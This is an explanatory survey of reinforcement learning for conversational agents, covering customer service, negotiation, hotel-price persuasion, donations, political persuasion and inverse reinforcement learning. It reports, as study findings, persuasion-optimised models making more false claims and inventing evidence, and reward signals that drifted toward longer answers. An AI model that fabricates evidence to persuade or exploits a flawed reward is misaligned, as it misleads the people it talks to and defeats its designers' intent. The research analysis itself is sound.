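The type of penalty also mattered. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty led to vouchers in 38.8% of conversations and a satisfaction score of 2.60. A fixed penalty cut the voucher rate to 24.6% but lowered satisfaction to 2.52. An adjustable penalty raised satisfaction to 2.74, with a voucher rate of 30.8%, slightly over budget.

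Unlike Suh and colleagues, Gao and colleagues compared RL directly with imitation, but a model played the customer in both training and testing and also gave the satisfaction scores. τ²-bench is a better check. Its customer-service tasks come from other industries, and success depends largely on whether the agent makes the right changes to the company's records. The RL agent completed 28% of the airline tasks, compared with 20% for the agent trained by imitation, and 47.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 43.9%. These gains are smaller than the gain in satisfaction, but they are harder to attribute to the agent learning to please one simulated customer.

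## Does reinforcement learning make systems better at negotiation and persuasion?

The food-delivery agent had to please customers without giving too much away. That conflict is sharper in a negotiation, because much of one side's gain is the other's loss. But success is easier to score. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) argues that the profit on a deal is a better reward for a negotiator than human ratings, since raters tend to prefer agreeable messages to tough ones.

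In 2017, a clear score was not enough to make RL agents good negotiators. Agents trained to bargain over books and hats learned to repeat their demands, and people walked away. Today's models write far better and were trained on a great deal of text about bargaining, so RL has more to build on but must also improve on a stronger baseline.

### Sellers of four sizes

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four versions of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, as sellers. The versions range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. On some terms of each contract, such as the price, the two sides always have opposing interests. On other terms, each side has its own preferred option, but the two sides care about them to different degrees. A seller who cares little about the delivery date can give way on it in return for a better price.

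If $U$ is the weighted total of what the seller gets from a contract, its value on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\tilde U = \frac{U - U_{\min}}{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}$$

where $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$ are the seller's worst and best possible contracts. The reward for a negotiation of $n$ rounds is

$$r = \big[\tilde U \text{ for a deal},\; -0.3 \text{ for none}\big] - 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{seller}}} - 0.05\,\frac{\max(0,\, n-9)}{3}$$

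where $n_{\text{bad}}/n_{\text{seller}}$ is the share of the seller's messages that the scoring program could not read. A deal worth 0.60 after 11 rounds, with one unreadable message in 11, earns 0.60 − 0.005 − 0.033 = 0.562. Even the worst contract beats no deal by 0.3, so this seller never has a good reason to walk away.

In the test, each seller negotiated 64 scenarios in each of nine kinds of deal with each of two buyers it had not faced in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, for a total of 1,152 negotiations. The score is the first part of the reward, so it runs from −0.3 to 1. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model.

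| Seller | Before RL | After RL, 104 steps | Gain | After RL at triple the learning rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | +0.001 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | +0.023 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | +0.063 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | +0.078 | 0.623 |

The gains were calculated from unrounded scores. At the original learning rate, the smallest seller got slightly better deals but closed fewer (90.9% against 93.9%), and the two changes cancelled out. The other three gains are statistically significant.

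Training had hardly changed the smallest model, so its result doesn't show that small models can't learn to negotiate. By the usual measure of drift from the original, it had moved less than a fifth as far as the largest model. Tripling the learning rate moved it about as far as the largest had gone, and it then gained 0.037. The 4.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.089 at the higher rate, more than any other model. For the two larger models, the higher rate had no detectable advantage over the longer run at the original rate.

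The trained 12-billion-parameter seller also beat Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra when they took the seller's role, by 0.086 and 0.097 respectively. It was already about level with them before RL.

How much the benefit grows with model size is less certain. Tabacof and Joglekar ran each setting only once, so their margins of error account for the choice of scenarios but not for random variation between training runs. The two small models also have a different internal design from the two large ones, and the largest used 6 to 13 times as much computation in training as the smallest.

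The ninth kind of deal, a used-car sale, never came up in training. Only two of the eight trained sellers in the table improved on it by more than the margin of error: the 12-billion model at the original learning rate (+0.032) and the 2.3-billion model at the higher one (+0.059). With 128 car negotiations per seller, the margin is about 0.03 either way, as large as the effects being measured. The study plan called for doubling the number of negotiations when the margin was this large, but the researchers could not afford it. The car results also call for caution because the 31-billion seller with the higher learning rate opened 78.1% of its car negotiations by speaking as the buyer.

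Changing the buyer can affect the results as much as changing the product. The smallest model filled its messages with code after training at ten times the original learning rate, yet its average score still rose by 0.050. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same family as the buyers used in training, but showed no detectable gain against Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012). If Terra had been the only test buyer, this run would have looked like one of the best.

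### Taking a larger share or making a better deal

A seller can earn more by taking value from the buyer or by finding a contract that suits both sides better. At the original learning rate, the two larger sellers gained mostly at the buyers' expense. The buyers' losses equaled 88% and 93% of these sellers' gains, and the total value of the deals hardly changed. At the higher rate, the buyers' losses equaled only about half of the sellers' gains, and the total value rose. The reward counts only the seller's share, so it was nearly the same for both results. The 31-billion-parameter seller scored 0.620 in one case and 0.623 in the other.

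The larger sellers also learned to make the first offer. Before RL, the 12-billion model named specific terms in its opening message in 2.4% of negotiations. After RL at the higher rate, it did so in 76.6%, and the 31-billion model did so in 99.7%. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 if the buyers had accepted these opening offers, but they actually scored about 0.13 less. An ambitious opening offer tends to pull the final agreement towards it, which may explain part of the gain from RL. But the 4.5-billion model gained the most while opening this way in only 20.7% of negotiations, and the study didn't include a scripted seller that simply names a high price and waits. It also didn't include a seller trained by imitation, so it shows how much RL improved a ready-made assistant but not whether another method would have improved it more.

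The penalty for failing to agree can shape how a negotiator learns. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer with the reward

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget, $P$ the agreed price and $C$ the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, paying $35 earns 0.75. Paying the full $50 earns 0, and so does walking away. Offering more than the budget costs a full point, so if the seller's cost is above the budget, the buyer does best to leave.

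Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and between steps 12 and 20 many negotiations ended in deadlock. A buyer that captures 90% of the available savings but closes only half its deals averages 45%, less than one that always settles for half the savings. The buyer then learned to make concessions and argue for its price, and its reward rose again. By the end, it outperformed models more than ten times its size, including against stronger sellers it had not met before and sellers told to be hostile.

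All of those sellers were language models, so the result may not hold with people.

### Hotel prices in a live service

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, has tested an RL-trained negotiator on real customers. The agent contacts hotel managers and tries to persuade them to change their room prices, for example to match a competitor. It has to work through a fixed procedure, keep several prices apart and avoid promising too much. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a method called REPO, which combines three signals. A reward model trained on people's preferences scores each reply. A language model judges its tone and whether it follows the procedure, and fixed rules check the numbers and forbidden terms. The last two signals add up to an adjustment $E$ between −100 and 100, and the total reward is

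$$R = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right)$$

with a plus sign if the reward model's score is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. A reply with a score of 2 earns 3 if $E$ is 50, 1 if $E$ is −50 and nothing if $E$ is −100. Breaking the rules can therefore wipe out the reward for an attractive reply but can't turn it into a penalty. When the developers notice a new fault, they can add a rule or edit the judge's instructions without collecting more human preferences.

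Three experts rated the system's dialogues in 30 real conversations at 4.63 out of 5 on average. Ordinary GRPO scored 4.30, direct preference optimisation 3.80 and the original model 3.43, while ordinary PPO made the model worse. The experts also reviewed 45 conversations in which an earlier model had made mistakes. REPO and imitation both fixed 93.3% of them, but REPO introduced no new problems in 75.6% of cases, compared with 31.1% for imitation. GRPO fixed only 71.1%. The choice of reward seems to have mattered at least as much as the use of RL.

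The live test covered 9,653 conversations. Hotels replied to the agent's first message in 58.9% of them, compared with 46.7% for the existing system, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%. That is about as good as Fliggy's human negotiators. But the existing system worked by recognising the manager's intent, so the test compares two generations of technology. The imitation-trained and ordinary RL models were not included because they did not meet the company's launch requirements.

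REPO trains the agent on the quality of its replies, and none of its reward signals depends on whether the hotel finally agreed. The agent closed more deals after this training, so the live result supports careful reward design more than it supports Levine's case for rewarding the final outcome.

### Social goals

The SOTOPIA benchmark puts two speakers in a social situation and gives each a private goal, which may conflict with the other's. A language model reads the conversation and scores how far each speaker achieved their goal, from 0 to 10. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, then tried several ways of turning the final score into a reward for each utterance. The table gives results for the hardest scenarios, with an imitation-trained model as the partner.

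| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| RL, every utterance gets the final score | 5.61 |
| RL, final score weighted by each utterance's contribution | 7.21 |
| RL, average of goal, relationship and information-seeking rewards | 7.81 |

GPT-4o read the whole conversation and estimated how much each utterance contributed, and a reward model learned to predict those estimates from only the conversation up to that point. When GPT-4o also saw only the conversation so far, the trained agent scored 6.69, no better than imitation. A polite question may look pointless until the other speaker's answer reveals what they want, and a judge who has read the answer can give the question credit.

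The agent was trained on one utterance at a time, but it did better over whole conversations because the reward reflected what came later. Rewarding good relationships and information-seeking also helped it reach its goals, which suggests that the speakers' interests often overlap in these scenarios.

GPT-4o scored the finished agent 0.97 points higher than an earlier system that had learned by imitation and from its own best conversations. Human raters scored it 0.48 points higher (5.89 against 5.41). The two extra rewards raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09. Yu and colleagues found improvements with five different judge models and five different partners, but agreement among models was not enough to predict how much improvement people would notice.

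### Donations and counselling

Few recorded conversations show anyone winning over a determined sceptic, so offline RL has few successes to learn from. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) rewrote the unsuccessful conversations. A language model reads a finished conversation and suggests what the speaker should have said at some point. A second model, fine-tuned on the human conversations, simulates how the conversation might have continued, and a language model scores the result. Offline RL then trains an agent on the old and new conversations together. Without the fine-tuning, the simulated listeners were too agreeable. Even with it, the second model tended to reply as an average listener would, so they also trained a "hard" version on the least successful quarter of the recorded conversations to simulate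 less receptive people.

The study used 1,017 conversations in which one person asks another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. The next table shows average donations. All the trained agents have 7 billion parameters.

| Agent | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitation of the best conversations after rewriting | $0.35 | $0.51 |
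| GPT-3.5 with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| RL on invented conversations | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| RL on human and rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The second and fifth rows give the most useful comparison because both agents learned from the same enlarged collection. RL did better than imitation with both kinds of user. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only on successful conversations becomes too optimistic and, when someone says no, pushes harder instead of finding out why.

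Only 15 people took part, though, and the donations to each agent had a standard deviation of 40 to 75 cents, so the five-cent lead over RL on invented conversations could easily be chance. The researchers report statistical significance only for the simulated users, half of whom had unfriendly or sceptical personalities.

The counselling test used the same method and again had 15 users. They rated how bad they felt from 1 to 5 before and after each conversation. The rating fell by 1.7 points with the RL agent, 1.4 with the agent trained to imitate the rewritten conversations, and 1.1 with the agent trained to imitate the original ones. The RL agent's lead was largest for practical help, where it scored 4.2 out of 5 and no other agent exceeded 3.4. For comfort, it tied at 3.5 with the agent trained by RL on invented conversations. Users gave the second rating straight after each conversation,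 so it doesn't show how they felt in the following weeks.

### Changing people's political opinions

The best measurements of persuasion come from studies that did not use RL in the usual sense. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The effect is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation.

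The study tested two ways of making Llama models more persuasive. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. The Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points.

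The reward model was used only to select among the Llama model's replies, and the Llama model was not changed. Even with perfect predictions, the selected reply would on average be more persuasive than about 92% of the replies the Llama model would write at that point, but it would always be one the model could already write. RL could in principle go further by making good replies more common and then improving on those. The result shows that a reward based on changes of opinion contains useful information, but not what training on that reward with RL would achieve.

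Selection helped commercial models less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies are too similar for selection to make much difference.

They conclude that training matters more than size. Their strongest evidence comes from two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in OpenAI's later training. One was 3.50 points more persuasive than the other, while they estimate that a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.19 points. OpenAI had not published what it changed, so we can't attribute the gap to RL in particular. Among the Llama models, size and selection mattered about equally. The 405-billion-parameter model took about 50 times as much computation to train as the 8-billion-parameter one, which by the same estimate adds about 2.7 points, compared with 2.3 for selection.

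The more persuasive versions made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, and tailored most of the texts to the reader. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the texts at three stages of training. The first stage trained it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasively. The second trained it to imitate persuasive arguments from a dataset that Anthropic published in 2024. The third used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO, to train it directly on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

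Imitation increased the average change of opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, and IPO added 0.03, which is not distinguishable from zero.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Talked with a model for about seven turns | Read a text on each of ten issues |
| Starting point for imitation | Chat model | Model trained on conspiracy websites |
| Examples for imitation | Earlier conversations by language models | Published arguments |
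| Use of preferences or reward | Reward model picks one of 12 or more replies | Model trains on pairs of arguments |
| Data for that step | 56,283 conversations | Pairs from the dataset already used for imitation |
| Effect of imitation | +0.26 points, not significant | 0.30 standard deviations |
| Effect of preferences or reward | +2.32 points | 0.03 standard deviations, not significant |

The difference in data may explain most of the disagreement. IPO used only arguments that the model had already imitated for ten passes, so the model had little left to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned from tens of thousands of measured human reactions and applied what it learned to new replies. Recognising a good reply may also be easier than writing one, as Swamy and colleagues argued about summaries, and selection uses that difference directly.

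The imitation results can also be reconciled, because imitation helps a model that does not yet do what the examples show. A model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites could learn a lot from well-made arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues' models had less to learn, because they were already following instructions to persuade and were copying conversations by similar models.

Interaction probably contributed too. A conversation offers about seven chances to pick a better reply, and each reply can respond to what the person has just said. But interaction can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which moved opinions by about 7 points. In the other study, GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though they were tailored to the reader. Something else about that study's texts, issues or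 measurements must have made persuasion harder to detect.

IPO may also have had a small effect that the study missed. With about 175 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.2 standard deviations, and Dalmiere and colleagues warn that their result does not establish that the two versions are equally persuasive. They also used a learning rate for IPO at least ten times lower than for imitation. Low rates are normal for this kind of training, but a method can look useless when it has barely changed the model, as with the smallest Gemma seller.

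### RL for persuasion, with simulated listeners

Other researchers have used RL to train the persuader itself, but with language models as the listeners. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the only reward was the change in the listener's belief. After training against a stubborn listener, a 4-billion-parameter model's average effect on the listener's belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and an 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.37 to 0.86. Both models also made up more of their evidence. These gains are much larger than any in the human studies, but a simulated listener cannot check a claim or lose patience unless it is designed to.

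Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make the listeners more varied. Their persuader is a prosecutor who presents evidence from historical London trials, and the listener is the court. Some listeners follow Bayes' rule, while others depart from it in ways that psychologists have observed in people. In one of the models, the belief in guilt after hearing the evidence is

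$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})^{\beta}\; P(\text{guilty})^{\alpha}$$

Bayes' rule is the case where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. Suppose the court starts at 50% and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian court moves to 80%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the court treats the evidence as only twice as likely if the defendant is guilty, and moves to 67%.

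Small models trained against a mixture of such listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against Bayesian ones. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini, so what the persuaders learned from the mixture carried over to another listener, though that listener was also a language model.

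## Can goals be inferred from human conversation, and does that make better agents?

Most conversations have no numerical outcome, such as a profit or a donation, that a designer could use as a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from what people said, and an agent can then pursue that reward in new conversations.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). The researcher knows which situations can arise, which actions are available and what an expert does, and looks for a reward that makes the expert's choices the best ones. In every state $s$, the expert's action $a^*$ must have at least as high an action-value as any alternative:

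$$Q(s, a^*) \ge Q(s, a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

A reward of zero for everything passes this test, because it makes every action equally good. Ruling out zero doesn't help much. Suppose one reward gives a support agent a point for solving the customer's problem. A second reward gives the same point, plus half a point when an upset customer calms down, and takes the half-point back when the customer gets upset again or the call ends. Any call that starts with an upset customer earns the same total under both rewards, so the same behaviour is best. Yet someone who read the second reward might conclude that the agent cares about customers' moods for their own sake.

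Ng and Russell chose among the candidate reward functions by preferring small rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it doesn't show what the expert wanted. Their condition also assumes that the expert always picks a best action, whereas people answer the same request differently on different days.

### The maximum-entropy solution

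Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this variation in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They assumed that people take better courses of action more often, but not always. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a course of action $\tau$, its probability is

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Two courses with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a course 2.72 times as likely. IRL then looks for the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable. Of all the distributions that match the chosen features of the expert's behaviour on average, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions of its own.

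In a conversation, the speaker controls only one side. A later version of the method therefore applies the same idea to each reply:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for the reply plus the average value of the next state, and $V(s)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The simplest case has a single decision. When a request is vague, the people in the records ask a clarifying question 75% of the time and answer at once the other 25%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 3, so the reward for asking must exceed the reward for answering by $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The records determine only this difference, so rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 101.10 and 100. An agent that pursues the inferred reward, and varies its choices as the formula assumes, asks with probability $e^{1.10}/(e^{1.10}+1)$, which is 75%, so IRL has only reproduced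 the behavior in the records.

The agent could instead always take the action with the higher reward. It would then always ask, just as a program that picks the most common reply would. In the sales records from the first example, the inferred reward for accepting the buyer's offer is higher by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, so an agent that maximised it would always accept and earn less than one that simply imitated the sellers. IRL infers what the sellers seemed to want, which may not be what the company wants.

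### When an inferred goal differs from a copy

Adding more turns does not by itself make IRL different from imitation. Let the reward for each reply be the logarithm of the probability that people give it, $r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. At the last turn, the probabilities add up to one, so $V = \log 1 = 0$. The turn before it therefore has no future value to add, and its $V$ is also zero. The same holds for every earlier turn, so the agent reproduces people's behaviour throughout the conversation. If the reward can be any function, IRL can always learn this one.

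Restricting what the reward can depend on changes the result. Suppose people are writing drafts for users, and the researcher lets the reward depend only on whether the finished draft suits the user. Asking first produces a suitable draft 90% of the time, and answering at once does so 40% of the time. If a suitable draft is worth $w$, the expected reward is $0.5w$ higher for asking. Setting this difference equal to 1.10 gives $w = 2.20$.

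Now the agent moves to a service whose users explain more in their first message, so answering at once succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent knows this, it can apply the same inferred reward, which gives asking an advantage of only 0.1 × 2.20 = 0.22, so it asks 55% of the time. An imitator has only the copied habit, so without records from the new service it would probably go on asking 75% of the time.

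This works only if the rewards the researcher allows include people's real reason for asking. People may have asked because a manager required it or because they thought it polite. The allowed rewards would not cover either reason, so the agent would stop asking when a person would have continued.

### Telling people from models

$Z$ is a sum over every possible conversation, which nobody can compute. Adversarial IRL avoids the sum by training a second model, the discriminator, to tell human dialogue from the agent's. The discriminator receives equal amounts of both and estimates the probability $D$ that a given piece of dialogue came from a person. The agent's reward is often $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which is positive when the discriminator rates the text as more likely to be human than the agent's.

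In the clarifying-question case, suppose the agent starts by asking half the time. People produced 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60%, of the questions, so the reward for asking is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. They produced a third of the immediate answers, so the reward for answering immediately is −0.69. The difference between the two rewards is again 1.10. Training makes the agent ask more often until it reaches 75%. The discriminator can then do no better than guess, and both rewards are zero.

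The adversarial form therefore also aims at imitation, but it trains the agent on its own replies, which helps with compounding error. It can also produce a different result when the agent is too limited to match people exactly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary imitation tends to spread a model's probability across everything the demonstrators said, while some objectives that score the model's own answers concentrate it on part of what they said. A small chatbot may do better with fewer kinds of sensible reply than with a wide range that includes nonsense.

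### Goals and mistakes look alike

The maximum-entropy method assumes that a mistake becomes exponentially rarer as the reward it loses increases. Even in the simplest case, the figure of 1.10 holds only for an assumed level of randomness. Someone who was ten times as erratic but cared ten times as much would also ask 75% of the time.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the problem is much more general. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner. The planner is the whole procedure, including biases, by which a person turns what they want into what they do. For any reward, some planner leads to exactly the observed behaviour. An employee who snaps at a customer may want to upset people and be good at it, or may want to help but have a bad temper. One could even describe the employee as wanting the opposite of everything they seem to want and always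 choosing the worst way to get it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule out the last description, even though it is contrived, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as short to write down as the true one. One such pair combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward for doing whatever the person in fact does. More records do not help either, because the competing pairs predict the same action in every situation.

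People often get around this problem by assuming things about one another, for example that someone who shouts in an argument may regret it. Armstrong has since suggested that language models could supply these assumptions, because they have learned from an enormous number of passages in which people explain, excuse and regret what they did. A researcher could describe the employee's outburst to a model and ask whether it reflected a goal or was a lapse. The proposal is reasonable, but the answer would come from common opinion about people and not from the employee's behaviour, so if common opinion were wrong, the inferred goal would be wrong too.

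### How RLHF is related

RLHF also infers a reward from human choices. Zeng and colleagues trace its formula for raters' preferences to older models of choice, which researchers used to study how people distinguish sensations and choose means of transport. The formula follows if a rater's impression of each reply is the reply's true reward plus a certain kind of random error. With two replies, the formula is the same as the maximum-entropy one. If 75% of raters prefer the clarifying question to the immediate answer, the two rewards differ by 1.10, as they do if 75% of speakers ask the question.

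Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both learn a reward from people's choices, but the choices differ. IRL learns from what a speaker chose to say, so the researcher has to assume what else the speaker could have said. In RLHF, a rater chooses between two replies, so the alternatives are known. The rater can also prefer a reply that speakers rarely give. For example, an employee with a queue of callers may answer at once, then read the transcript later and agree that asking a question would have been better. RLHF can learn from that later judgement instead of the hurried choice that IRL learns from.

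For this reason, RLHF can do more than copy its demonstrators. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because a rater who prefers a confident reply may value confidence or may have mistaken it for accuracy.

### Early experiments on dialogue

In 2011 Senthilkumar Chandramohan and colleagues used IRL to build a user simulator for spoken dialogue systems. They treated the user as the expert and looked for a reward that explained the user's choices. In 2019 Ryuichi Takanobu and colleagues used adversarial IRL to train the dialogue system itself, which helped users with tasks in several domains. Their learned reward scored every turn, so the system got feedback throughout the conversation instead of only at the end. It completed tasks more often than earlier systems.

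In *Dialogue Generation*, Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) applied adversarial IRL to open conversation. Using about 157,000 short dialogues from film scripts, they trained a reward model to score each word of a reply. Human judges preferred the IRL system's replies to those of an imitation-trained network in 44% of comparisons, preferred the network's in 27%, and rated the rest as ties.

Other judges scored single replies from 0 (unusable) to 2 (relevant, natural and interesting). The table shows three adversarial systems alongside the imitator. The entropy bonus rewards a system for varying its replies.

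| System | Average score | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.40 | 69% |
| Discriminator, no entropy bonus | 0.39 | 70% |
| Discriminator with entropy bonus | 0.53 | 59% |
| IRL with word-by-word reward and entropy bonus | 0.54 | 59% |

Most of the gain appears with the entropy bonus, which helps stop a system from giving the same reply to everything. The more detailed reward added almost nothing to these scores, although judges who compared the last two systems directly preferred the IRL system by 36% to 27%. The judges often disagreed with one another. Li and colleagues trained their system to write one reply at a time and left passing rewards between turns to future work. The experiment therefore does not test planning over several turns, where an inferred goal might matter most.

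### What imitation has already inferred

The experiments in this part and the next mostly score single answers to instructions. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that standard fine-tuning on demonstrations already solves one form of IRL, called inverse soft-Q learning. Their proof treats each token as an action that extends the text, counts later rewards in full ($\gamma = 1$) and puts no extra penalty on the reward. The IRL method then maximises the left-hand side of this equation, averaged over the demonstrations:

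$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The first step only regroups the values, since the value of the finished text is zero. The second step uses the maximum-entropy formula for $\pi$. The right-hand side is the quantity that imitation maximises, so the two methods have the same solution.

A fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for every token, but they work poorly on their own. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total, and short answers score best. When Li and colleagues trained four models on this reward, GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-trained models in only 40% to 51% of comparisons, depending on the model and the benchmark.

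They got better results by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s)$$

Models trained on this reward won 55% to 67% of comparisons. Their scores on MT-Bench, the one multi-turn test, rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10. All the training used the same 100,000 demonstrations, so the gain did not come from new data.

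The clarifying-question case suggests where it came from. Suppose the halfway copy asks 60% of the time and the finished imitator 75%. The odds of asking have doubled from 1.5 to 3, so the reward for asking is $\ln 2$ higher than the reward for not asking. RL with a drift penalty of strength 1 doubles the odds again, to 6, and the agent asks 86% of the time. The reward pushes the model further in the direction imitation was already taking it, and computing that reward doesn't require knowing why anyone asked. The extra push helps if fine-tuning stopped too early, but it overshoots if 75% was right.

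A similar reward can help with new requests, where the theory leaves room for IRL to differ from imitation. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used the model before any fine-tuning as the baseline, then ran RL on prompts from another collection without example answers. Mistral-7B's average score on four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after imitation to 32.43, whereas extending the imitation from two passes through the data to six lowered it to 24.22. Llama 3 8B's accuracy at following instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but its accuracy on graduate-level questions that called for step-by-step reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

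Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues used IRL in place of standard fine-tuning in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method learns from a fixed set of demonstrations and accounts for how each token affects what can follow. Zeng and colleagues, who include Wulfmeier, report that the model trained this way performed well on its tasks and kept its outputs varied. That variety would be useful in a chatbot, since imitation and RL can both leave a model repeating a few stock phrases.

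### A goal made of eight features

IRL can also differ from imitation by limiting what the reward depends on. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method in which the reward can depend on only eight features of an answer. These are its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple discriminator learns which combinations of features distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers.

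Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote some answers for adults and others for children. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained version to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
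| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Imitation, then RL on helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | not reported |

When there were many demonstrations, the inferred reward worked best when used after imitation and could not replace it. PARED alone outperformed imitation when there were few demonstrations, which is consistent with the idea that a simple goal takes fewer examples to learn than a complete way of writing.

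The last row shows whether the demonstrations contributed anything beyond the two scores. For Qwen they did, since RL with the obvious hand-written goal of raising both scores made the imitator worse. The hand-written goal did better than the inferred one for Gemma 3 4B, where RL on the two scores won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED after imitation won 61.8%.

The discriminator also needs regular retraining. The first discriminator tended to score longer answers higher. When Wiliński and colleagues left it unchanged, the imitation-trained model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, and the model won only 58.1% of comparisons. With retraining, the average stayed near 648 tokens. An inferred reward describes how the demonstrators differ from the model at the time the reward is inferred, so it becomes out of date as the model changes.

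### Reasoning tasks

The largest gains over imitation come from problems with checkable answers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested adversarial IRL with three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of academic questions. Adversarial IRL did better than imitation in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. On school mathematics, where people wrote the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy after IRL and 70.1% after imitation.

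The count of seven uses the best of three versions in each case. Scoring only the end of the solution usually worked best. When the reward model scored every token, the same Qwen model reached only 38.4% in mathematics. The learned reward also helped in choosing among finished answers, as picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts did better than picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings.

These results depend on being able to compare final answers. A discriminator can easily learn to recognise the expert's style instead of good reasoning. To discourage this, Fanconi and colleagues counted a model's solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's, which in mathematics is close to having an answer key. Conversation lacks such a check, because two good replies to an unhappy friend may have nothing in common.

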